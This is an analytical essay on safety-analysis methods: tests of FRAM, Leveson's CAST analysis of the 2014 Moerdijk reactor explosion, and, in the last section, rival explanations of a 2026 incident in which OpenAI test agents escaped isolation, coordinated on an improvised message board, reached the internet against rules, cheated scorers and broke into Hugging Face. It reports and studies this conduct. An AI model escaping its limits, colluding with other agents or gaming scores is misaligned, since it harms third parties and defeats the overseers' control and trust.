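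Suppose on a hospital ward the pharmacy delivers a drug, a nurse gives it and a doctor reviews the patient. Each step is late on one shift in ten, and the patient is harmed only if all three are late on the same shift. If the delays are independent, that happens on one shift in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every delay is caused by a single condition, such as a staff shortage, that always delays all three steps, it happens on one shift in ten.

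Most real cases presumably fall in between. Suppose the ward is short of staff on one shift in ten, and each activity is late 55% of the time on those shifts and 5% of the time on the others. Each activity is still late on one shift in ten overall, so someone who checked them separately would notice nothing unusual. But all three are now late together on about one shift in 60.

A claim of resonance is therefore a claim about dependence, and the hospital can test it against its records. Over 1,000 shifts, it should see about one triple delay if the activities are independent and about 17 if they depend on staffing in this way. It wouldn't have to wait for patients to come to harm, because it could count how often two activities are late together. Any given pair should be late together about 10 times if the activities are independent and about 32 times if they depend on staffing.

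Hollnagel also allows variation in one function to dampen variation in another, as when a nurse notices that a drug has arrived late and hurries. Triple delays would then be rarer than one in 1,000. Because the theory allows them to be either more or less common than that, the analyst has to specify in advance which connections amplify variation and which dampen it.

It is also hard to tell from records whether activities share a cause of delay or whether a delay passes from one to the next. The two problems need different fixes, since more staff would help with a shared staff shortage, while a small stock of drugs on the ward would help with late deliveries. To tell them apart, someone has to disturb one activity on purpose and see what happens to the others, which is roughly what Grabbe and colleagues did.

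### How the Munich team tested the model

Grabbe and Bengler had built the overtaking model with two colleagues. It has 285 functions, of which 210 are foreground functions, meaning they may vary significantly. Even if each of the 210 could only be normal or disturbed, there would be about 10⁶³ combinations. The team disturbed only two functions, the driving of the car in front and that of the oncoming cars.

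Each participant followed a car travelling at 80 km/h along a straight road and had to overtake it through gaps in the oncoming traffic. In some runs the car in front weaved, braked and accelerated abruptly. In others the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100, which shortened the gaps from 10 and 12 seconds to about 8 and 10. The participants repeated these runs with a truck in front, and again in fog and rain, for nine runs each. Half of them also had a countdown to hurry them. It doesn't seem to have made them feel more pressed than the others, though almost all of them tried to overtake before it ran out.

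According to the model, disturbing a function should change the functions directly downstream but not unconnected ones. The team checked this for a selection of the driver's own functions, such as judging distances, keeping in lane and merging back. They measured some with simulator data and others by asking drivers to rate the timing and precision of what they had just done. They multiplied the two ratings into one score, which can hide a change, because the score stays at 12 if a driver's timing goes from 3 to 4 and precision from 4 to 3.

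They then counted how many of the predictions were right and set 70% as sufficient. A review of other studies had found that this was the lowest level researchers treated as acceptable.

Despite their paper's title, Grabbe and colleagues did not measure reliability. They argue that a FRAM model depends so heavily on its makers that two teams, or even the same team working twice, are unlikely to produce the same one, so a standard repeat test seems inappropriate. They recommend combining sources of information instead, such as interviews, observation and simulation. But they also accept that a method can be valid only if it is reliable. Even an excellent result would have shown that this team's model worked, but would have been little evidence of what another team would produce with FRAM.

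### What the predictions were worth

In the basic scenario, without the countdown, 79% of the predictions were right when the car in front drove erratically, which met the team's standard for the model. When the oncoming cars sped up, 53% were right, which fell short of it.

The first result is much weaker than it looks. The published percentages and the list of wrong predictions imply the following counts.

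| Disturbance | Functions predicted to change | Functions predicted not to change |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front drives erratically | 22 of 23 changed | 5 of 5 changed |
| Oncoming cars speed up | 5 of 8 changed | 4 of 7 changed |

When the car in front drove erratically, almost every function changed, including all those that the model's connections implied would stay the same. Guessing that every function would change, without having seen the model, would have been right 96% of the time. For the oncoming cars, the same guess would have been right 60% of the time. In both cases, the guess would have been more accurate than the model.

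Accuracy hides this because a model that predicts change scores well when change is common. Researchers who validate such methods often use a stricter measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses. Grabbe and colleagues decided against it, partly because they thought it too harsh for such a large model. Using the counts above, the coefficient is about −0.09 for the car in front and 0.05 for the oncoming cars.

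The model's poor result may be partly due to the team's way of detecting changes, which was probably too sensitive. They estimated drivers' normal variation using the 95% confidence interval around the group's average in undisturbed runs. Such an interval normally describes uncertainty about the average, not how much individual runs differ, and with 20 drivers it extends less than half a standard deviation either way. If half the variation in scores came from differences between runs by the same driver, two undisturbed runs would differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The team would then usually find a change that nobody had caused. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that having people drive the undisturbed scenarios twice would have shown normal variation better.

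The other scenarios don't strengthen the case for the model. Across all six combinations of road conditions and countdown, accuracy ranged from 64% to 79% for the car in front and from 27% to 67% for the oncoming cars. Overall scores were often similar, but the functions the model got right frequently differed between scenarios. For example, when a truck replaced the car in front, the outcome changed for 53% of the functions tested with faster oncoming traffic.

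The experiment also tested only the individual connections along which resonance is supposed to travel. Resonance itself needs several variations at once, but no run combined an erratic car in front with faster oncoming cars to show whether the two disturbances had a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. Grabbe and colleagues point out that a function might respond only when several upstream functions vary together, so a connection could be real even though disturbing one function had no effect. That may be true, but analysts could explain away any failed prediction of change this way unless they name the required combination beforehand.

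The researchers conclude that such experiments can refine selected parts of a FRAM model but can't prove the whole model valid, and they advise against relying on the approach for final decisions about safety-critical designs. They also can't tell whether the errors came from FRAM or from how they applied it.

### Leveson's objections and Hollnagel's purpose

Leveson begins her criticism of FRAM in *Safety III* by arguing that, to an engineer, a FRAM diagram is a specification, a description of how a system works, and that analysing it is a separate, later step. She finds FRAM almost identical to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s, and knows of no way to analyse a FRAM diagram.

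She also rejects Hollnagel's claim that FRAM has no built-in model. Hollnagel relies on his assumptions about everyday adjustments and resonance, just as engineers who calculate the lift of a wing rely on the physics of airflow. She rightly says that such a set of assumptions is a model in science.

Some of her examples also count against the assumptions. Corrosion that weakens a tank is not an approximate adjustment. Brakes stop a car because they perform as designed, and they fail because they don't, so their success and failure have different explanations. These examples are convincing evidence against the claim that all accidents arise from everyday adjustments, but some accidents still may. Leveson suggests one kind that might fit, in which a pilot's corrections make an aircraft's swings larger.

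However, Patriarca and colleagues list many published FRAM analyses of complex real systems, including studies of the 2006 mid-air collision over the Amazon, the Fukushima disaster and the Macondo oil well blowout. Leveson missed these, writing that she had looked for such an analysis and found none. She also admits that she has no experience with FRAM and "cannot evaluate it", although she has spent the previous ten pages evaluating it.

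Hollnagel would probably accept much of her point about specifications. In a passage she quotes, he says FRAM is meant to represent how something is done, has been done or could be done, and is not exclusively a method for safety or risk. If that is all FRAM is for, the Munich experiment tested it against a standard Hollnagel never set. Grabbe and colleagues allow for this. They think a sound theory and a model that experts find credible may be enough for understanding a system, but that the predictions have to be right if FRAM is used to measure or predict variation.

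The separation no longer holds once an analyst recommends something. Suppose an analyst uses FRAM to study the hospital ward and recommends keeping a stock of drugs at the nurses' station, because late deliveries make nurses late. The analyst is predicting that the stock will make nurses late less often. If the delays really come from a shortage of staff, the ward will have spent money without fixing them.

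### What safety experts made of FRAM

A method that predicts well is of little use if people can't apply it. In *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods in safety*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) consulted 29 safety experts, 11 in interviews and 18 in two focus groups. The focus groups considered a railway procedure in which a signaller closes a stretch of line so a crew can work on it. They read Hollnagel's definitions and looked for ways in which variation in different steps might resonate.

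Of the 13 people who already knew FRAM, 11 showed they understood the definitions and 10 found complex examples. Of the five with little or no experience, only three understood the definitions and two found complex examples. One participant complained that resonance was "a metaphor that doesn't really speak to me".

An ordinary chain of events can represent some of the examples without the resonance metaphor. Participants described how a closure could end up in the wrong place because someone had requested the wrong location or the signaller had put a reminder in the wrong position. In each case, one mistake carries through to a later step, which some participants called a "knock-on effect". Farooqi and colleagues also didn't compare the examples with incident records, so the exercise tested whether people could apply the definitions, not whether the combinations they found occur on railways.

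Across the interviews and focus groups, 13 participants valued FRAM's attention to variation and to dependencies between functions. Eight thought it helped analysts find more detailed recommendations, which is relevant to the charge that systemic models yield no fixes. But eight called it slow and complex, and nine reported difficulties in applying it, including five who had experience with it. One participant said the outcome was "too vague for practical use". These figures count only participants who raised a point, so more may have agreed, and nobody checked the quality of the recommendations.

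FRAM's advocates report similar barriers. Patriarca and colleagues say that analysts need access to the people who do the work, which is hard to get, and that diagrams of large systems can become overwhelming. There is also no clear rule for when to stop adding detail. Slater, in *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, calls the method underused and suggests that its versatility may be partly why, since some people use it to build computational models and others to write narratives. He proposes a standard reporting tool. If analysts adopted one, researchers could more easily compare two teams' models of the same work and measure how well they agree, which Grabbe and colleagues did not address.

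### Numbers and missing tests

Four of the experts wanted FRAM to quantify human error, because their managers expect figures to support a business or safety case. Hollnagel has resisted this, saying that FRAM should represent how a system varies, not calculate probabilities. Others have tried anyway. Patriarca and colleagues describe studies that score the variation in each function and adjust the score according to whether a connection amplifies or dampens it. Some researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random state for each function and records how often large variations result. Another group uses software to check whether any combination of states in a model breaks a safety requirement, but this takes so much computing that it is limited to small models.

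These techniques usefully make an analyst's assumptions explicit, but they can't show that the assumptions are true. Farooqi and colleagues note that the numbers depend on expert judgement. In the hospital example, someone would have to specify how strongly a staff shortage delays each activity, and the simulation would reproduce whatever effect they had entered. A log of late deliveries, doses and reviews would be better evidence than even the most elaborate simulation built without such data.

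Rae and colleagues complained in a 2020 manifesto that safety science rarely tests its theories, and the research on FRAM fits the complaint well. Patriarca and colleagues narrowed 1,760 search results to 193 documents, and 13 of the 355 authors had contributed to more than 40% of those documents. Many studies compare FRAM with other methods. In one on ships, participants using FRAM identified organisational hazards that they could not get from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to one outcome. This suggests FRAM widens the search for hazards, but a longer list may also contain more that don't matter.

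The method is supposed to start from how work normally goes, but Patriarca and colleagues concede that studies of past accidents very often rely on official reports. An analyst who uses these reports depends on what the investigators chose to record.

Patriarca and colleagues cite the manifesto in support of a safety science built on rigorous observation of practice. Yet their form for classifying studies had entries for model size and software, and none for whether anyone had checked the model's predictions. Two years later, and 18 years after Hollnagel first described FRAM, Grabbe and colleagues still found no formal testing of its reliability or validity. There is more and more material for such tests, because most of the recent growth has been in studies that model work before anything has gone wrong. Researchers doing these studies could name the connections they expect to matter most,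 then check those predictions against the following year's records.

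## The Moerdijk explosion and the fixes that different methods produce

Nobody checked the quality of FRAM's recommendations, but an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, lets us check those of some other methods. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the explosion, and several analysts then applied different methods to the Board's report. One of them, Leveson, used CAST, her STAMP-based procedure.

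### How the reactor exploded

On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators at Moerdijk were restarting a unit with two reactors after workers had replaced its catalyst pellets. Before adding hydrogen, the operators had to circulate a liquid called ethylbenzene through the reactors and heat it. The liquid trickles down over the pellets, and a flow of nitrogen helps spread it evenly.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* draws on the Board's report to describe what went wrong. The nitrogen flow was about 240 kg an hour, half of what the designers had specified, and the flow of ethylbenzene through the second reactor fell almost to zero twice in the last hour. Some pellets therefore stayed dry. Ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets and gave off heat, which the liquid carried away from the wet areas but not from the dry ones. The dry areas became hot enough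 to start a further reaction, with copper oxide, that released gas.

The gas could normally escape to a flare, which burns it off. But at 22:16 the liquid in a vessel connected to the second reactor rose too high, and a safety device closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The outlet was still closed about half an hour later, when the pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 within two minutes and the reactor exploded. Debris landed up to 800 metres away. DutchNews.nl (2019) reports that two workers suffered slight injuries and quotes a prosecutor who called it "pure luck" that the explosion did not become a major disaster.

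Nobody at Shell had thought such a reaction possible. In 1977 the company had heated ethylbenzene with the catalyst it used at the time and found no reaction. It later switched to another catalyst. In 2011 the manufacturer of the new catalyst changed its production process, which left considerably more of certain chromium compounds in the pellets. When Shell screened the changed pellets for risks in 2014, it assumed their properties were the same as before and did no laboratory tests.

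### What the official investigators concluded

According to DutchNews.nl's summary, the Board concluded that Shell was not fully aware of the plant's risks, did not follow its own procedures properly and had not learned from earlier incidents. One of these happened in 2010 at a Shell plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, where the temperature during heating rose many hundreds of degrees above the Moerdijk reactors' design temperature. The Nanhai reactor survived, partly because the outlet to the flare opened early enough. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak.

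Leveson quotes some of the Board's recommendations. The Board told Shell to change how it analyses risks, re-examine risks it had previously ruled out, and carry out new analyses with a team that could be critical enough. It also wanted Shell to pass on technical knowledge and lessons from past incidents to the employees who manage safety risks.

Meijer (2019), in *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*, reports that judges also fined Shell €2.5 million for failing to prevent the explosion and for breaching emissions limits. A fine gives a company a reason to be careful, but engineers can't learn from it what to change.

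### Leveson's analysis, from the reactor to the regulator

An analyst using CAST starts by naming the hazards and the constraints that should prevent them. At Moerdijk, one hazard was an explosion or fire, and one constraint was to keep the chemicals under control at all times. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up.

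The analyst works upwards through this diagram. For each controller (a person, department or computer), the analyst lists its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, and why. The reasons cover what the controller believed about the state of the plant, which Leveson calls its process model, and the context, such as training, workload and instructions. The analyst then considers problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, before making recommendations.

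Leveson's main findings were as follows.

| Controller | What it did or failed to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control system | Left the heating to the operators | Its configuration covered only normal production |
| Operators | Heated too fast and did not stop the process | Their instructions lacked key limits, and they expected alarms during a restart |
| Plant safety managers | Never analysed the heating phase | They believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst |
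| Plant operations managers | Allowed incomplete instructions and inexperienced staff | They thought the restart was low risk |
| Shell's design division | Provided too few temperature sensors, and relief valves that were too slow | It assumed such a reaction was impossible |
| Catalyst manufacturer | Did not point out the change in the pellets | The change was within the agreed specifications |
| Dutch regulators | Missed the plant's failure to follow its own safety rules | They had few resources and mostly checked that procedures existed |

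The analysis of the operators' actions shows how the method works. The design manual said to heat the unit by 30°C an hour, but the manual was too technical for the operators who wrote the work instructions, and the limit was missing from the version they used. The control-room operator, his team leader and an engineer settled on 50°C an hour. At about 21:30 the operator thought the unit was warming too slowly and added heat, which pushed the rate above 50°C an hour. His screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. Neither he nor his team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which operators do only once every three or four years. Calling this "operator error" would be accurate, but it would give Shell little idea of what to change.

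Leveson criticises how Shell judged its own safety, one of the company-wide problems she identifies. Shell relied mainly on the number of leaks, which had been falling. It had surveyed the plant's safety culture only once in four years, when 28 of more than 800 employees answered questions at a managers' meeting. Neither the leak count nor the survey could have revealed that the company was wrong about the chemistry.

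Some of the analysis is guesswork. Leveson worked from the published report, and she says her diagram "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell". She argues that this matters little, because somebody should hold each responsibility, whoever it is. That is reasonable for a general lesson, but a recommendation has to reach the right person. For example, she had to assume that the Moerdijk plant, not Shell's design division, chose the new catalyst.

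Leveson also writes that in STAMP all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure inadequate to prevent them. No accident could contradict this, so it is unfalsifiable. But her more specific explanations can be tested. Chemists could heat ethylbenzene with pellets made before and after the manufacturer's change. If both reacted equally strongly, the change would not explain the explosion. The operators based the 2014 instructions largely on those for the unit's 2011 restart, when heating was also hard to control but the reactor did not explode. Poor instructions were therefore probably not enough by themselves to cause the explosion.

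### Which recommendations someone could act on

The table checks whether three of the Board's recommendations and four of Leveson's are actionable.

| Recommendation | Who should act | Is the change definite? | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: change how Shell analyses risks | Shell | Partly | None |
| Board: carry out new risk analyses with a critical team | Shell | Yes | None |
| Board: pass on lessons from incidents | Shell | Partly | None |
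| CAST: record safety assumptions and retest them after changes | Plant operations managers | Yes | Indicators that an assumption may no longer hold |
| CAST: redesign the control system to help with restarts | Plant operations managers | Yes | None |
| CAST: change contracts so that suppliers report critical changes | Shell and its suppliers | Yes | None, but anyone can check the contracts |
| CAST: rethink how regulators supervise companies | Dutch regulators | No | None |

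On this small sample, Leveson's recommendations are somewhat more definite about who should do what. But her analysis also contains many vague ones, such as improving hazard analysis and studying the safety culture. She says the flaws in the reactor's design "need to be fixed" and leaves the details to a qualified chemical engineer, which is sensible, since she admits to knowing very little about the field. Her analysis therefore contains no design for a safer reactor.

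Both sets of fixes mostly lack signs that would show whether a fix had worked, although these would often be easy to add. For example, if Shell redesigned the control system, one sign of success would be that the flow of ethylbenzene through the second reactor stayed close to the required 22 tons an hour during the next restart.

The work instructions left out the nitrogen flow. Putting back the designers' figure of 475 kg an hour, an obvious fix, would have given operators little more than a quarter of the nitrogen they needed, even if they followed the instructions exactly. Shell found after the accident that wetting the pellets properly takes about 1,700 kg an hour, which it could discover only by checking whether the pellets got wet.

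### What the benchmarking exercise compared

Leveson wrote her analysis for an exercise run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which keeps a database of major chemical accidents. Allford and Wood (2021), in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise*, explain that volunteers applied various methods to a set of past accidents, then judged the methods by agreed criteria, including ease of use and the kinds of information each method produced. The organisers did not aim to recommend a single best method. Slides from the Joint Research Centre (2018) show that six of the original eleven teams finished.

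The Moerdijk team compared four methods in a summary published by the Joint Research Centre (2018). Leveson used CAST, Frank Verschueren used AcciMap, and Bert Wolting used Storybuilder, a database that records the paths accidents take. Tanja Heinimaa assessed STEP, which places the actions of each person or machine on a timeline, but she relied mainly on an earlier study and did not analyse Moerdijk in detail.

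Only one analyst applied each method, so the exercise cannot separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Leveson invented CAST, so her analysis probably shows the method at its best, but it does not show whether other analysts would reach the same findings. The 30-analyst study by Hulme and colleagues, which found only weak to moderate agreement, is better evidence of how consistent analysts are.

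Leveson claims in the team's summary that CAST gives much more useful information than other methods and that dozens of evaluations support this. Her colleagues were not convinced. In the margins, Wolting asks for proof, and Verschueren wants the advantage shown in other cases, such as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

Another team used CAST without her. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop* describes how Wood and two colleagues studied the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in England. They used STEP for the sequence of events, AcciMap and a method called Tripod Beta for the direct causes, and CAST and AcciMap for the indirect ones. This shows that other people can apply CAST, but the team had already learned a lot about the accident from the other methods before using it.

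CAST's clearest contribution at Moerdijk was a set of questions. Wolting, using Storybuilder, reported no serious gaps in the information, while Leveson found several dozen unanswered questions in the same accident. She asked, for example, who assigned operators who had never done this kind of restart, whether that person knew they hadn't, and why two contractors' employees were working beside the unit. These are good questions, but they would have been more useful during the investigation, when someone could still have answered them. Most of the facts in her analysis, including the missing limits, the Nanhai incident and the regulators' high opinion of Shell, came from the Board's report.

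The CAST analysis was long and demanding. Leveson's document runs to more than 65 pages and has no single diagram of what went wrong, which she acknowledges as a drawback. According to the Joint Research Centre's summary, some members of the NTSB complained about the number of recommendations when they saw a CAST analysis of the Asiana crash at San Francisco airport. Wolting thought the other methods' diagrams were easier for readers to follow, and that CAST suits cases where someone wants a broader analysis. Heinimaa pointed out that a narrow technical question may not need a complete method.

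A long list of recommendations is also hard to use unless the analyst ranks them. A manager who can afford only ten of forty changes may well choose the cheapest, or those that embarrass nobody.

### What Hopkins and Leveson disagree about

Hopkins would be stricter about what belongs on the list, since he wants investigators to concentrate on but-for causes that someone can control.

This rule would remove some of Leveson's findings. She lists the operators' failure to open a pressure-relief system by hand as an unsafe action. But the Board concluded that opening it would most likely have made no difference, so the failure was not a but-for cause of the explosion. She also criticises the emergency alert sent to residents' phones, which did not reach everyone. The first alert went out an hour after the explosion, so problems with the alert could not have caused it either.

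Leveson has good reason to mention the alert, because the next accident might release something more dangerous. An investigation can reveal weaknesses that happened not to matter this time, but listing them separately would help readers see which changes might have prevented the explosion.

The two also disagree about how to interpret Reason's model. According to Hopkins, Leveson claims that the model treats each failure as the cause of the next, assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors, and leaves out conditions established years earlier. He rejects all five claims, pointing to the model's latent conditions. His examples are the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which resulted from management decisions before launch and not from unsafe acts by the crews. He sees nothing wrong with Leveson's approach, which he calls very similar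 to Reason's.

Hopkins seems right about Reason, but a search for failed defences could still miss the unsafe interactions between working parts that Leveson stresses. Leveson says of Moerdijk that "none of the physical controls failed" until the reactor and the connected vessel burst. By closing the outlet, one device kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. An investigator looking for a broken safety device might have overlooked it.

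The example is less clear-cut than Leveson suggests, because a software fault may have caused a control to fail. She reports that the control system reset itself after the first of two high-level alarms that night but not after the second, so the outlet stayed closed. The Board could not explain why, and she thinks someone should examine the software closely.

Hopkins's rule doesn't exclude such interactions. If the outlet had been open, the gas might have escaped, as it did at Nanhai, and the designers had the power to change how the device worked. He could therefore count the device's design as a latent condition. Investigators who use Reason's model might still not think to look for it, but the Moerdijk case doesn't show that they need CAST, because the Board's report had already described how the device trapped the gas. A better test would give several teams the raw evidence from a similar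 accident, assign half of them to each method, and count how many found the interaction.

The Moerdijk explosion suggests a weakness in picturing barriers as separate slices of cheese. Hopkins writes that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not. At Moerdijk, several barriers were weak because Shell's engineers wrongly believed the reaction was impossible. They did not choose relief valves that could cope with it, safety staff did not analyse the heating phase, and nobody told the operators which warning signs to take seriously. Hopkins allows for such dependence, but an investigator who repaired each barrier separately could miss the most useful fix, which was to test the belief.

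### Why investigators seldom use systemic methods

Most investigations of chemical accidents are far less detailed than this. *Analysing accidents and lessons learned* (Wood, 2018) reviewed 108 reports in the European accident database. About 40% drew only technical lessons, such as those about faults in equipment or procedures. A similar share also considered how the site managed safety, and only 18 reports went on to examine organisational factors, such as corporate leadership.

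Lack of expertise is part of the reason. Allford and Wood describe a 2012 workshop at which many inspectors of chemical sites did not feel they or their colleagues knew much about investigation methods. Companies and regulators train people mainly for routine safety work, and most of them rarely see a major accident. Wood adds that investigators normally reserve methods such as STAMP, FRAM and AcciMap for disasters because they take so much skill and money. By then it is too late to prevent the disaster, so she wants simpler tools for the people who analyse small accidents and near misses.

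Underwood and Waterson, whose interviews with safety experts led them to a similar view, also compared three methods on a single accident. They analysed the February 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England, which killed one passenger, using AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian investigation model based on Reason's. All three let them examine the system as a whole. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, but the other two presented the findings more concisely, and Underwood and Waterson concluded that Reason's model was still viable. Because the same researchers applied all three methods, the comparison is weak evidence of how other investigators would fare with them, but it gives a busy investigator no strong reason to switch from Reason's model.

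Finland may have found an easier way to get investigators to look further. Wood noticed that Finnish reports stood out for the warning signs they identified, and that Finnish authorities clearly used a template for recording organisational factors. She infers that the template improved the analyses. Her inference rests on at least three reports, and better training of Finnish investigators could also explain the difference.

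The Joint Research Centre could test the template by giving it to a random half of the inspectors who send it reports. Deeper reports would be encouraging, but inspectors can fill in a section on organisational factors without anything changing at the plant. The trial should therefore also record how many of the recommended changes each company had made a year later.

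## The rival explanations of the 2026 Hugging Face incident

An official board investigated the Moerdijk explosion, and the analysts who later disagreed about methods all worked from its report. When AI agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, the company that ran the agents wrote the main report itself and decided what outside investigators could examine. At least five explanations have appeared since, and they lead to different remedies.

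### What happened

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to pursue a task over many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

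### Five explanations

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies Perrow's theory to the incident. OpenAI blames poor alignment, meaning that its models did not behave as their developers intended, as much as poor security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI also admits to weaknesses in its incident response, which Axios puts in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

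California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames how OpenAI governed its testing and has sued the company. According to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, from TRT Haber, he calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sees the problem more in the system around the models than in the models themselves.

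Few of these accounts spell out what would refute them, so the table draws out what each one implies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it recommends | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident | Serious incidents will continue even at careful companies | Accept some incidents and prepare to respond | Years without one after a redesign |
| Failure of alignment and security | The conduct grew during training, before the attack | Change the training, strengthen isolation and monitoring | Models without that training behave the same way |
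| Failure of incident response | Companies that stop tests at early warnings avoid breaches | Clear rules on who must stop a test, and when | Breaches are as common where staff stop tests early |
| Governance failure | Companies that supervise testing poorly have more incidents | Legal liability for unsafe testing | Well-supervised companies have just as many |
| Systems problem | Any capable model will find the gaps in its surroundings | Enforce limits from outside the model | Changing only the model's behaviour prevents most break-outs |

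All five explanations could be true of the same attack, because each identifies a factor without which the attack may not have happened. They differ on which change would do most to prevent the next attack.

### Evidence about training and isolation

OpenAI's case that alignment failed rests mainly on training records. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task and so makes whatever the model did more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. As the run went on, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often, sometimes earning rewards for it, and shared more data through unapproved channels.

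These trends came before the attack, so they are more useful than another description of it. However, OpenAI looked for them afterwards, with monitoring software it had adjusted to recognise what happened in July. The same charts for models that never attacked anyone would also help, since those models may show the same trends.

An experiment at Anthropic, another AI company, gives the training explanation some independent support. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article of 16 October. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one hacking exercise it reportedly attacked systems outside its task.

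The same article reports a more specific explanation from Brad Knox, of the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. In the July test, an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and cheating goes unnoticed with probability p, then cheating scores p on average, which beats admitting failure whenever p is above zero. With a penalty of c points for getting caught, the average would be p − (1 − p)c. If the penalty were 9, cheating would beat admitting failure only if the chance of going unnoticed were above 90%.

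This remedy is specific and easy to apply. But the agents were taking a test, not training, so their scores could not reinforce any behavior. A penalty would deter only models that earlier training had already taught to pursue high scores, so Knox's explanation depends on the explanation about training.

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that controls built around predicting a model's behaviour are "the wrong approach entirely". But OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' versions use. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the boundary around a model matters, though OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and doesn't name the models it tested.

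Boundaries can also fail. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws. Most agents never joined in. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them, and if that means 20,000 or more, at most about 6% used the main message board. Many presumably finished or ran out of time before finding the board, but some found it and refused to take part, so the same surroundings did not produce the same conduct in every agent.

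### Warnings that staff did not act on

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. Staff found unauthorised changes to the service, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

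OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Babcock & Wilcox's warning about Davis-Besse got lost in a similar way before Three Mile Island. Fixing the known flaws was not enough, because the agents soon found others. Keeping the tests stopped until someone understood the board would have prevented this attack, though perhaps not a later one. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms they had rightly dismissed.

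One of OpenAI's remedies is easy to act on. It requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anyone with the logs could check whether staff follow this rule.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It is much easier to catch an incident after studying it, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate with this claim. If false alarms are common, staff will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

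Bonta's lawsuit could produce better evidence about the earlier warnings. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but made only 27 of these incidents public. If many of the alleged incidents came before July and involved agents escaping isolation, OpenAI could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. Bonta's case would be much weaker if most came later or were trivial.

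### Whether it was a normal accident

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which resembles Perrow's definition of a system accident as an unanticipated interaction of multiple failures. Three things that might each have been manageable alone occurred together: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

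A detail in OpenAI's report supports Perrow's argument that safety devices add new connections. The agents built their message board on an internal service that existed partly to reduce their direct contact with the outside world, and that service became their main way of reaching it.

But the attack fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling poorly. The agents started the new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Hundreds of agents joined within hours once the attack began, but staff had already had days to act, or weeks counting from the first board in May.

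The interaction was also not entirely unexpected, since staff had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet in May. As at Three Mile Island, whether the accident meets Perrow's definition depends on who must have failed to foresee the interaction. Such escapes are also not very rare. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, and the Fortune article counts more than 100 similar incidents involving leading laboratories. The full combination seen in July may have been unusual, but agents can evidently escape without all of it.

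The incident-response explanation explains what happened in July better than normal accident theory does, because OpenAI restarted a test without understanding how its agents, which had recently escaped their limits, had organised themselves. But we can infer little from this about whether a more careful company would eventually have a similar incident.

### How one theory supports opposite advice

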